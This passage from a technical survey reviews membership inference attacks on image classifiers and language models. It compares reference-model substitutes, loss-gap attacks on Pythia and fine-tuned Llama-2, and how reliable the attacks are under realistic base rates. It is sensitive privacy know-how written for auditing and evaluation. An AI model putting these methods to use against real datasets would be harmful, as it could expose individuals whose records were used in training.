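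The attacker needs only the target's outputs and doesn't have to know its architecture. The main assumption is that the target's usual score on an unseen example can be predicted from the example's visible features. The attack's success seems to depend on the data. The results below are for an FPR of 0.1% and are converted from the precision Bertran and colleagues report.

| Dataset | TPR, quantile regression | TPR, LiRA with 8 shadow models |
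|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet | 28% | 7.8% |

They suggest that the 25,000 CIFAR images available for training the predictor were too few. But the attack roughly matched LiRA with 64 shadow models on tables of only about 5,000 records, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the predictor needs fewer examples to learn which records in a table are difficult than to learn which photographs are.

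Quantile regression's lead on ImageNet is over LiRA, which is weak with few models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared quantile regression with RMIA using a single reference model. On ImageNet, quantile regression had an AUC of 0.708 and RMIA 0.722, and both had a TPR of 0.06% at an FPR of 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, the TPR at that FPR was 1.19% for RMIA and 0.08% for quantile regression.

Quantile regression also doesn't always save time. One training run on CIFAR took Bertran and colleagues about 30 minutes, but the search for good settings brought the total to 4 hours. Liu and colleagues needed 307 minutes for quantile regression on CIFAR-10, compared with 203 minutes for eight reference models. Bertran and colleagues found that the same settings worked on all three image datasets, so later users may be able to skip most of the search.

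*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the predictor can hide the signal it is supposed to reveal. The predictor learns from the target's scores on non-members, which already reflect what the target learned from similar members. If training on one invoice also makes the target more confident about others with the same layout, the predictor will predict high confidence for that layout, and the member's own high score will look normal. A reference model avoids this because it never trained on the member.

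To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on business invoices, and generated synthetic invoices so that members and non-members looked alike. The predictor trained well and showed no overfitting. The pinball losses of members and non-members overlapped heavily. If the predictor had left the membership signal intact, members would have scored above its predictions and had larger losses.

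The overlap alone doesn't prove absorption, because it would also appear if the target had memorised little. On the synthetic invoices, quantile regression found 10.0% of members at an FPR of 3%, slightly more than the 8.0% that LiRA found with four references. The real invoices are better evidence that the predictor misses a signal that exists, because LiRA found 40.7% of members there and quantile regression found only 16.0%.

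### Querying the target on similar images

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training. The attacker queries the target model on many images similar to the original, called neighbours. The average and spread of the target's log-odds on these neighbours replace those of the reference models on the original image. The attacker can pick the most similar images of the same class from a test set, or use an image generator to make variations of the original.

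Using neighbours in place of reference models assumes that the target's score on a nearby unseen image is about what a reference model's score would be on the original. This fails if the neighbour is too different, because a clear photograph of a truck is a poor guide to how difficult a half-hidden one is. It also fails if the neighbour is too similar, because a target that memorised the original will be unusually confident about a near-copy too, and comparing the two will cancel the membership signal. In one example, generated images close to a member scored like the member itself, while looser variations scored more like the member did under models that never trained on it. The right distance depends on the image and on whether the target memorised it, which is what the attacker is trying to find out.

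The distance between the neighbours and the original matters less if the attacker uses an early checkpoint, a copy of the target saved near the start of training. The attacker scores the neighbours on the checkpoint and the original on the finished model. The checkpoint has learned general patterns but has memorised few individual images, so even close neighbours tend to score as they would if the original were not in the training data. But the checkpoint is also worse at difficult images in general, which could inflate the scores of difficult non-members, as with references that stop training too early.

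The researchers tested the attack on 500 images, each in the training data of 32 of 64 models. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for generated neighbours scored on an early checkpoint. DP-SGD is a training method with a differential privacy guarantee, and RelaxLoss is a defence without one.

| Dataset and training | Target's loss alone | Neighbours | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
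| CIFAR-100, no defence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CINIC-10, no defence | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary records, because the researchers gave all 500 images wrong labels to increase memorisation. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, LiRA found only 8.4% of members at this FPR. Wrong labels also make calibration less necessary, because nearly every mislabelled image is difficult for a model that hasn't trained on it. The benefit on correctly labelled images, which vary much more in difficulty, remains untested.

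The figures are also optimistic because the researchers reported the best of 36 image generator settings and chose the checkpoint that revealed the most. An outsider who doesn't know the members can't make these choices. Poor neighbours can also weaken the attack. On CIFAR-100 without a defence, neighbours from the test set lowered the TPR from 99.3% for the loss alone to 74.9%, and an early checkpoint raised it back to 99.0%.

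### Many references from one training run

An attacker can train one reference model and generate variations of it instead of training many. Liu and colleagues do this with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the model's final-layer weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights affects the training loss less. Each set of weights drawn from it acts as another reference model.

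The variations are cheap but not independent, because they all come from the same training data. Liu and colleagues therefore split the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of training data, $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$, and a part that remains when the data is fixed, $\sigma^2_{\text{fixed}}$. With $K$ trained references and $M$ variations of each, the variance of a non-member's score minus the reference average is

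$$\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\left(1+\frac{1}{KM}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{fixed}}$$

Drawing more variations shrinks only the second term. If the reference happened to train on unusually few trucks, for example, all its variations will do poorly on trucks. If both terms equal 0.5, the total variance is 2 with one ordinary reference, 1.5 with unlimited variations of that reference, and 1.1 with ten independently trained references.

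Even so, the attack did well on small images. With one trained reference, it found 13.1% of members on CIFAR-100 and 2.8% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA found 13.2% and 4.1% with 64 references, and 6.2% and 1.7% with eight. The formula alone can't explain why the attack beat eight-reference LiRA, since eight independent runs should give a better average. The variations probably help by giving a steadier estimate of how much each example's score varies, which is hard to get from eight numbers.

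*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* presents LIBRA, an attack that adapts the idea to large models that generate text about images. Developers often fine-tune such models by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter. In the paper's experiments, an adapter had about 10 million weights, compared with billions in the full model.

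1. Fine-tune one adapter for the same public base model on the attacker's own data.
2. Continue training and save the adapter at regular intervals.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the saved weights.
4. Draw 15 adapters from it, attach each to the base model and score the example.
5. Subtract the average of these scores from the target's score and divide by their standard deviation.

On the real invoices, LIBRA found 38.3% of members at an FPR of 3% when the target was Qwen2-VL, close to the 40.7% LiRA found with four trained reference models. When the target was Idefics2, LIBRA found 38.0% and LiRA found 28.7%. Each test had only 300 non-members, so an FPR of 3% means nine false positives, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

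LIBRA cut training time from 5.7 GPU-hours to 1.3, but scoring every document with 15 adapters took longer than with four models, so the total was 8.5 hours, only slightly less than LiRA's 9.0. With four sampled adapters, the total was 4.3 hours. In a separate comparison, four sampled adapters found slightly more members than four trained references at an FPR of 3%, but had a lower AUC (0.771 against 0.794).

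The sampled scores also vary too little, as expected when all the references come from one training run. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each document, aiming for an FPR of 3%, the actual rate was 12.7%. Widening the Gaussian reduced it to 9%. LIBRA can rank documents well, but an auditor shouldn't rely on its stated error rate for any one document. LIBRA also depends on knowing how the developer fine-tuned the target. When the target used a much smaller type of adapter than the attacker's, LIBRA found only 5.7% of members at an FPR of 3%, and LiRA and RMIA did worse.

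### Access and performance compared

The last column compares each substitute with trained reference models in the same study. The studies used different data and metrics, so the shares can't be used to rank the substitutes across studies.

| Substitute | Access to the target | Extra training | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Weights | Further training of a copy | 58% of the AUC gain on CIFAR-10 |
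| Quantile regression | Outputs | One predictor, plus tuning | 12% of LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10, but 3.6 times its TPR on ImageNet (8 shadow models) |
| Neighbours with early checkpoint | Outputs and a training checkpoint | None | 88% of LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, 21% with DP-SGD |
| Laplace approximation | Outputs | One reference | 70% of LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10, 99% on CIFAR-100 (64 references) |
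| LIBRA | Outputs, and the same public base model | One fine-tuning run | 94% of LiRA's TPR on Qwen2-VL with real invoices (4 references) |

A developer who audits their own model has the weights and can save checkpoints, so they can use all five methods. An outsider usually has only the outputs, so they can't use forgetting or early checkpoints. If they can train one model, the evidence on small images suggests it should be a reference model. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and colleagues, quantile regression found 0.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, no better than guessing. RMIA with a single reference found 0.7%, and the Laplace approximation raised this to 2.8% with the same training time.

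## What the loss gap reveals about language models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each one from the tokens before it. Its loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the average over these predictions:

$$\ell(\theta,x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss gap is the reference models' average loss minus the target's. A small gap per token adds up over a long text. With one reference and a gap of 0.1 per token on a 200-token text, the target assigns the whole text a probability $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as high as the reference does. Two models that never saw the text can easily differ by this much because one handles its subject a little better, so an attacker can't treat the ratio as the odds that the text was in the target's training data.

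Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of prompts and responses but count only the loss on the response. An attacker should then average the loss over the response alone. Models that learn to predict text also have more to memorise than models that only label it. In *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(x)*, Makroo, Kasa and colleagues compared text classifiers on nine datasets and found that those that model the text together with its label reveal the most about which texts they were trained on.

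### Loss ratios and common references

Carlini, Tramèr and others applied the comparison to large language models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated many texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for passages copied from its training data. To decide which texts to check, they ranked them by GPT-2's log-perplexity (the loss defined above) divided by either a smaller GPT-2's log-perplexity or the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A low ratio suggests that GPT-2 memorised the text.

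Subtracting the target's loss from the reference's can rank texts differently from dividing one by the other. Suppose the target has a loss of 0.5 on a licence notice and the reference has 1.5, while on a rambling forum post they have 3.0 and 4.2. The difference ranks the post first, because its loss gap is larger (1.2 against 1.0), but the ratio of target to reference loss ranks the notice first, because its ratio is much lower (0.33 against 0.71). The ratio favours texts that the target can reproduce almost word for word, so it suits a search for copied passages. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests both measures on several collections of synthetic text. On one called Stanford, the ratio had an AUC of 0.781 and the difference 0.742, but both found 8.0% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

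Compressed size is a crude substitute for a reference loss. A compressor detects repetition within the text, so a page that repeats one word a thousand times no longer ranks high merely for being predictable. But a compressor contains no information about language, so a famous proverb compresses no better than an ordinary sentence of the same length, although any large model predicts it easily. If the attacker divides an average loss by a total size, longer texts get lower ratios, so the comparison is fair only between texts of similar length.

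Hardly anyone can train a fresh reference for a large language model, so attackers use models that already exist.

| Reference | What it shares with the target | What it fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same family | Tokenizer and training data | Size, and it trained on the members too |
| Earlier checkpoint of the target | Architecture, tokenizer and order of the data | Amount of training, and it has seen the early members |
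| Base model of a fine-tuned target | Architecture, tokenizer and pre-training | Adaptation to the subject and style of the new data |
| Another developer's model | Perhaps much of the web text | Usually architecture, tokenizer and mix of data |

The smaller model is contaminated in the sense described earlier, since it trained on every member and on none of the non-members. The comparison works only because a larger model memorises more. But a larger model also predicts difficult text better in general, so the gap is positive on non-members too, and its size varies with the text.

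An earlier checkpoint is a proper reference for any text the model had not yet trained on when the developer saved the checkpoint. For texts the model had already trained on, the attacker measures only how the loss changed afterwards, and the loss may even have risen as the model forgot them. The checkpoint has also had less training than the final model, which tends to inflate the gap on hard texts. Outsiders rarely have checkpoints of a commercial model and don't know the order of its training data.

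### Why pre-training leaves a faint trace

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text, usually in about one pass. Each text is new to the model when it comes up, so its loss at that point is a loss on unseen data. The model then takes one small step based on that text and the others in its batch, followed by many thousands of steps on other texts. As a result, members end up with only a slightly lower loss than non-members. This difference is the generalisation gap, and the average loss gap for members equals it, so that is small too.

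Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, studied how corpus size and the number of passes over the data affect attacks. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data, its order and many checkpoints. In most Pythia models, attacks were close to guessing at the start of training, improved sharply over the next few thousand steps, and then slowly got worse as the model saw more data. The members tested at each checkpoint came from the latest 100 steps, so the decline isn't due to the model having more time to forget them. In a second set of models, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained for 55 billion tokens, some made one pass over their data and others made up to 14 passes over a smaller set. The attacks' AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

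Texts also resemble one another much more than photographs do. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in a non-member also appear in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for computer code, even though the developers had removed duplicate documents. A model may therefore have trained on much of a non-member in pieces, which lowers its loss on the full text. A text is easiest to detect when nothing else in the training data could have lowered the model's loss on it in the same way, as with the isolated records that Long and colleagues selected.

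When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members whose overlap with the training data was at most 20%, the AUC of the raw loss on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780, while the AUC of the loss gap rose only from 0.559 to 0.595. Papers with so little overlap are unusual, and the reference model also had a high loss on them, so subtracting its loss removed most of the apparent signal. Difficulty calibration should have this effect, because the selection changed the non-members and not what the model had memorized.

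Overlap also matters because an attacker may be looking for information rather than exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with words of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss gap flagged only 4.0% of the altered arXiv papers and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia articles. A paraphrased business plan can reveal as much as the original, but the attack would usually classify it as unseen.

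The reference models add to the difficulty, because a training corpus large enough to match the target model's will probably contain many of the same web documents.

### Near-random results on Pythia

For their main test, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of several sources in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. They used texts of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200. Their reference model was StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer. The table gives the AUC for the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters.

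| Source | Loss alone | Loss gap | Loss divided by compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| Whole Pile (10,000 of each) | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 |

The loss gap was the best attack on most sources, but its AUC never reached 0.6. On the whole Pile, its AUC rose from 0.511 for a model with 160 million parameters to 0.558 for the largest. GitHub is an exception, probably more because of the test than the model. Duan and colleagues had filtered out non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and code is so repetitive that only unusual files remained as non-members. The loss gap corrects for unusual files, and its AUC was no higher on GitHub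 than elsewhere.

With eight different reference models, the AUC for detecting the largest Pythia model's training data on Wikipedia ranged from 0.510 to 0.579, and StableLM gave the highest. A smaller Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 0.517 on Wikipedia but did better than StableLM on arXiv papers, at 0.581. Averaging the scores from all eight did not help, perhaps because the models split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare.

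StableLM's training data overlapped heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that StableLM worked best as a reference because it had trained on far more text and so matched the target's loss on non-members. But the same reference failed on OLMo, another open model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the loss gap had an AUC of 0.488 on Wikipedia and 0.501 on Reddit. That model had trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, several times as many as Pythia, so there may have been little sign of membership to detect.

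### Texts from the wrong years

Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for pre-trained models. They usually didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. But newer texts mention new people, events and products, so a method can separate the two groups without detecting membership.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the Wikipedia members, which date from before March 2020, and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The new articles shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. On the same model, the largest Pythia, this change raised the AUC from 0.516 to 0.680 for the raw loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the loss gap. With arXiv papers, the best-performing attack's AUC rose from 0.723 with non-members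 from August 2020 to 0.795 with non-members from June 2023.

Calibration made the error worse here, though it had removed a similar error for medical papers, probably because the reference model had trained on more recent text than the target. StableLM's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so it predicted text about new topics better than Pythia did. Its loss on the new articles was low compared with Pythia's, which lowered their loss gaps and made them look even less like members. An older reference would have predicted the new articles poorly too, and the gap would have separated the groups less well.

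An attacker who sets a threshold using non-members that are newer than the members gets many more false positives than expected. When thresholds were set to give a false positive rate of 1% on newer Wikipedia articles, the false positive rate on non-members from the same period as the members was 7.5% for the loss gap and 9.8% for the raw loss.

The simplest way to expose a flawed test is to try to tell members from non-members without querying the model, for example by looking for dates in the text or training a classifier on word counts. In a valid test, such a baseline can do no better than guess. If it does better, an attack that succeeds on the same texts may only be relying on the same differences. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 paper by Das, Zhang and Tramèr, *Blind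 baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*, whose title summarizes its result. Duan and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the earlier test sets, so they don't claim that dates explain all of the earlier attacks' success.

### Attacking with 128 trained references

Duan and colleagues used a single existing model as the reference in each comparison, so their weak results could mean either that the target models had memorised little or that the reference was poor. Hayes and colleagues settled much of this question by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on C4, a large collection of web pages, and attacking them with LiRA. Each attack used 128 reference models with the target's architecture and settings, about half of which had trained on any given text.

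They trained each target model for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, following a well-known rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
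| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The attack works on pre-trained models, but not well. Its AUC also has no simple relationship to model size. Hayes and colleagues expected it to stay roughly level because the amount of data grew in step with the model, and they don't have a firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were more vulnerable to the attack at every false positive rate they examined.

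Adding reference models improved the attack substantially at first, but the gains then levelled off. For the model with 140 million parameters, the reported improvements work out to an AUC of about 0.56 with one reference model, 0.63 with eight and 0.68 with 64. Going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The AUC with one reference model is close to what Duan and colleagues found on the Pile. The models and data differ, but this suggests that their result was weak partly because they used only one reference model, and that even an unlimited number would not have produced a strong attack.

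At low FPRs, the share of members found was tiny. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the same model, 713 were members. If these texts came from the full pool of 7 million members and 7 million non-members, the attack had a TPR of about 0.010% at an FPR of 0.004%, or two and a half times the TPR that guessing would achieve. If only 1% of the candidate texts were members, about one in forty of the texts it flagged would be a member.

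None of the 713 texts was easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most likely text, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating those tokens. In this experiment, the texts that revealed their membership hardly overlapped with those that were easy to extract. The search for copied passages in GPT-2's output started from texts the model had already generated, a very different group from the texts whose loss reveals membership.

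The attack's classifications also varied a lot between training runs. For an average member, the probability of a correct classification was 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.143 across targets. Members that appeared late in training were easier to detect, which fits the idea that later training partly erases a text's effect. Longer texts and texts with distinctive words were also easier to detect.

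More passes over the training data made the attack much stronger. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half of its data, which kept the total amount of training the same, and the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They then trained the 140-million-parameter model repeatedly on datasets of two sizes.

| Passes over the data | AUC, 7 million texts | AUC, 524,000 texts |
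|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| 2 | – | 0.864 |
| 3 | – | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.797 | – |
| 13 or more | – | close to 1 |

The first value is lower than the 0.683 for a single pass because the learning rate followed a different schedule. Despite the overall improvement, at very low false positive rates the attack sometimes found fewer members after a later pass than after an earlier one.

A duplicate in the corpus acts like an extra pass over that text. Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicates weakened attacks. Hayes and colleagues saw almost no change in attack performance, from 0.683 to 0.680, but their filter removed only about 4% of the texts in C4, so it can't have affected many members.

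The largest model in this study had about a billion parameters, and nobody has run this kind of attack on a model close to the size of today's commercial ones. Commercial models often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which should weaken the signal for a typical text. But they are also much larger and may train on valued sources several times, both of which could strengthen the signal.

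Someone who suspects that a model was trained on a whole collection of documents can combine the weak signals from each one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks on large language models still work, but only with multiple documents. If scores for single documents are Gaussian and give an AUC of 0.55, members average only 0.18 standard deviations above non-members. The average over 1,000 independent members would be 5.6 of its own standard deviations above the non-member mean, which is easy to detect. A small difference in date or style between members and non-members adds up in the same way, so a test on many documents needs even better matched non-members, especially if someone wants to use the result as legal proof.

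### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning reverses most of the conditions that protect pre-training data from detection. When a developer trains a finished model for several passes on 10,000 medical conversations, for example, each conversation affects the model more than a pre-training text does, and the model trains on few other texts afterward. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can use that model as the reference, because it has the same architecture and tokenizer but was never trained on the new data.

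The base model is a weak reference because it knows less about the subject. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia for three passes on 10,000 synthetic lessons and compared its losses with those of the base model. The average gap was 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. Well-matched references would have given non-members an average gap of zero. Therefore 0.331 of the members' gap, or about 84%, came from learning what such lessons look like in general, and the remaining 0.062 came from membership.

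This bias does harm because it varies from text to text. Terms that occur throughout the new data become much easier to predict, in non-members as well as members. Chen and colleagues found that about 1.8% of tokens in members had gaps more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with the 0.3% expected from a Gaussian distribution. A few such tokens can dominate the average and give a non-member a very high score.

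*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each and used the base models as references. They trained all of GPT-2's weights for three passes, but only a low-rank adapter for Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters. The last column is for their own attack, EZ-MIA.

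| Data and model | AUC, loss alone | AUC, loss gap | TPR at 1% FPR, loss gap | TPR at 1% FPR, EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 5.2% | 66.3% |
| AG News, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 14.7% | 82.6% |
| WikiText, Llama-2 | 0.553 | 0.623 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| AG News, Llama-2 | 0.691 | 0.844 | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| XSum, Llama-2 | 0.579 | 0.799 | 5.5% | 17.6% |

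The loss gap has a higher AUC than the raw loss in every row, and these AUCs are mostly far above those for pre-trained models. However, its TPR at a low FPR is disappointing. On image classifiers, calibration usually helped most at low FPRs and did little for the AUC. Here the pattern is reversed, probably because the base model doesn't reflect the adaptation to the new subject and the non-members with the largest bias rank near the top.

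EZ-MIA uses the same two models but compares them token by token. It keeps only the positions where the target's top prediction for the next token is wrong, and at each one subtracts the reference's log-probability for the correct token from the target's. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. Training changes little where a model already predicts the token confidently, but where the model is wrong, each training step greatly raises the probability of the correct token, though only in texts in the training data. On WikiText, fine-tuning improved the correct token's rank at 69% of these positions in members and 52% in non-members. At positions where the model's top prediction was correct, the figures were 32% and 28%.

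Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at tokens that become less likely after fine-tuning. These drops in probability occur because fine-tuning moves probability towards the vocabulary of the new data. They are a little smaller in members, since training on the text itself counteracts them. Large gains in probability were almost equally common in members and non-members. Their attack slides windows of various lengths along the text and counts how often the reference's loss is higher than the target's, ignoring by how much. Over eleven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.839 and a TPR of 14.6% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 0.754 and 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

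Another remedy is a better reference model. An earlier attack, SPV-MIA, prompts the target to generate text like its training data, then fine-tunes a reference on that text so that the reference also learns the subject. In tests by Ilić and colleagues, this raised the AUC on WikiText with GPT-2 from 0.810 to 0.899 but lowered it on XSum from 0.961 to 0.927. Perhaps the generated text sometimes repeats training examples, so the reference learns those too. An attacker who has similar data can fine-tune a reference on that instead, or sample many references from one fine-tuning run, as *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* proposes.

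Lu and colleagues detect members without a reference model. They put a similar text before the example and measure how much this improves the target model's prediction of the example. The improvement is smaller for members because a model has less left to learn from a text it trained on. On a set of news summaries, the attack found 51.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

These successes don't seem to come from flawed test sets. Chen and colleagues drew members and non-members from the same collections and included a baseline that uses only which words occur in a text. Its AUC was 0.499, 0.498 and 0.502 on three of the datasets, about the chance level expected in a fair test.

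Repeated passes explain only part of the difference from pre-training. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, EZ-MIA found 54.1% of members at an FPR of 1% after just one pass, and 90.2% after three. The small dataset must matter too, since a single pass over it ends before the model has had much time to forget.

The fine-tuning method made an even larger difference. On XSum, EZ-MIA found 99.0% of members at an FPR of 1% when fine-tuning updated all of Llama-2's weights, and 17.6% when it trained only an adapter. For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. Ilić and colleagues tested only one adapter size, and an adapter that learns less from the data would also leak less. A developer who chooses an adapter for privacy should check both how well the model performs on new text and how easily an attacker can detect its training data.

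All of these attacks assume that the base model was not trained on the fine-tuning data. This is plausible for hospital records, but less so for news articles or Wikipedia. If the base model has already memorised a text, fine-tuning on it can lower the loss only a little, so the gap will be small even though the text was in both training sets.

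## How reliable the attacks are under realistic conditions

EZ-MIA found 99% of the members at a false positive rate of 1% when fine-tuning had updated all of Llama-2's weights. But if only 1% of the candidate texts were members, half of the texts it flagged would be non-members. Most experiments use conditions that an outsider can't count on. In most, half the candidates are members. In many, the evaluator also sets the threshold using the true labels and attacks networks that are far more confident about their training data than about anything else.

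### When members are rare

An attack's precision depends on the share $\pi$ of candidates that are members:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

On image classifiers, the loss gap achieves a TPR of about 2% at an FPR of about 0.1%. In the city of 100,000 people with 1,000 members, an attack with these rates would flag 20 members and 99 non-members, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. If half the people were members, the same attack would flag 1,000 members and 50 non-members, and 95% of its flags would be correct.

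A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the TPR divided by the FPR, which is 20 here. If 1% of candidates are members, a flag is right about 17% of the time. That increase from 1% may interest an insurer deciding whom to investigate, but it does not establish anything about the person. To be right 95% of the time at the same 1% base rate, an attack would need a TPR about 1,900 times its FPR.

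When Watson and colleagues removed members from their test so that non-members dominated, the attack's accuracy rose, because an attack that labels nearly every example a non-member is then nearly always right.

An attacker can also set the threshold to limit the share of accusations that are false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) does this by scoring how well each candidate fits the distribution of non-members, then adjusting the probabilities before comparing them with a chosen limit. The attacker still has to estimate that distribution, so mismatched data can cause errors with this method too.

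### LiRA on better-trained networks

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) changed these conditions together in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. For each set-up, they trained 256 networks and attacked each in turn, using the others as shadow models. The baseline used the training settings of Carlini and colleagues. The second set-up added common measures against overfitting, including more augmentation, dropout and a stronger penalty on large weights. The third also started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

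The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for the full attack, which uses models trained with and without each image. The thresholds come from the shadow models and are chosen for a target false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

| Training | Test accuracy | TPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
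| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| The same, with pre-training | 97.0% | 0.6% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

Much of the drop in the attack's success came from better training. The baseline network's accuracy was only six points lower on unseen images than on training images, but its average loss was 71 times as high. The extra measures cut that ratio to 1.9, and pre-training cut it to 1.4. Across 41 configurations, a higher ratio usually went with a higher TPR (a rank correlation of 0.78), so a developer can use the ratio as a rough warning without running an attack.

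The attack most similar to the loss gap in these tests is the version of LiRA that uses only reference models and the same standard deviation for every image. With thresholds set on the target, its TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.5% to 1.5% with the extra measures and to 0.3% with pre-training. On CIFAR-100, the full attack's TPR fell from 15.8% to 3.1% with the extra measures and to 2.4% with pre-training.

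The re-evaluation's conclusion that this protection comes "at no accuracy cost" is slightly overstated, because without pre-training, test accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on Purchase. Pre-training also doesn't always protect the later data. In the *Nature* audit of medical models, about one image in ten was highly exposed in a pre-trained transformer.

The source of the threshold mattered much less at this FPR. When 1% of the samples were members, the baseline attack's precision was 51.3% if the evaluator set thresholds using the target's true labels and 51.2% if the evaluator used shadow models instead.

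At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, a threshold set with the membership labels allowed no false positives, because each target had only about 25,000 non-members, so precision was necessarily 100%. When the thresholds came from shadow models instead and 1% of the candidates were members, average precision was 94.7% for the baseline, 66.5% with measures against overfitting, and 49.1% when pre-training was added to those measures.

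Those averages are unreliable because so few members were flagged. A single false positive on a network from the second set-up lowers that network's precision from 100% to about a third. The FPR in that set-up averaged 0.033% instead of 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. One network out of 256 with an FPR of about 7.5% would produce almost exactly these figures. So the thresholds probably worked on nearly all the networks and failed badly on very few, but an attacker with one target can't tell whether the threshold worked on it.

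### Whether a second run flags the same images

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. They counted an image as flagged in a run if the attack identified it in at least one of the 128 networks that had trained on it. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged an average of 2,142 images in at least one of two runs, and 954 of those in both. Across all 12 runs, it flagged 4,833 images at least once, and 367 of those (7.6%) in every run.

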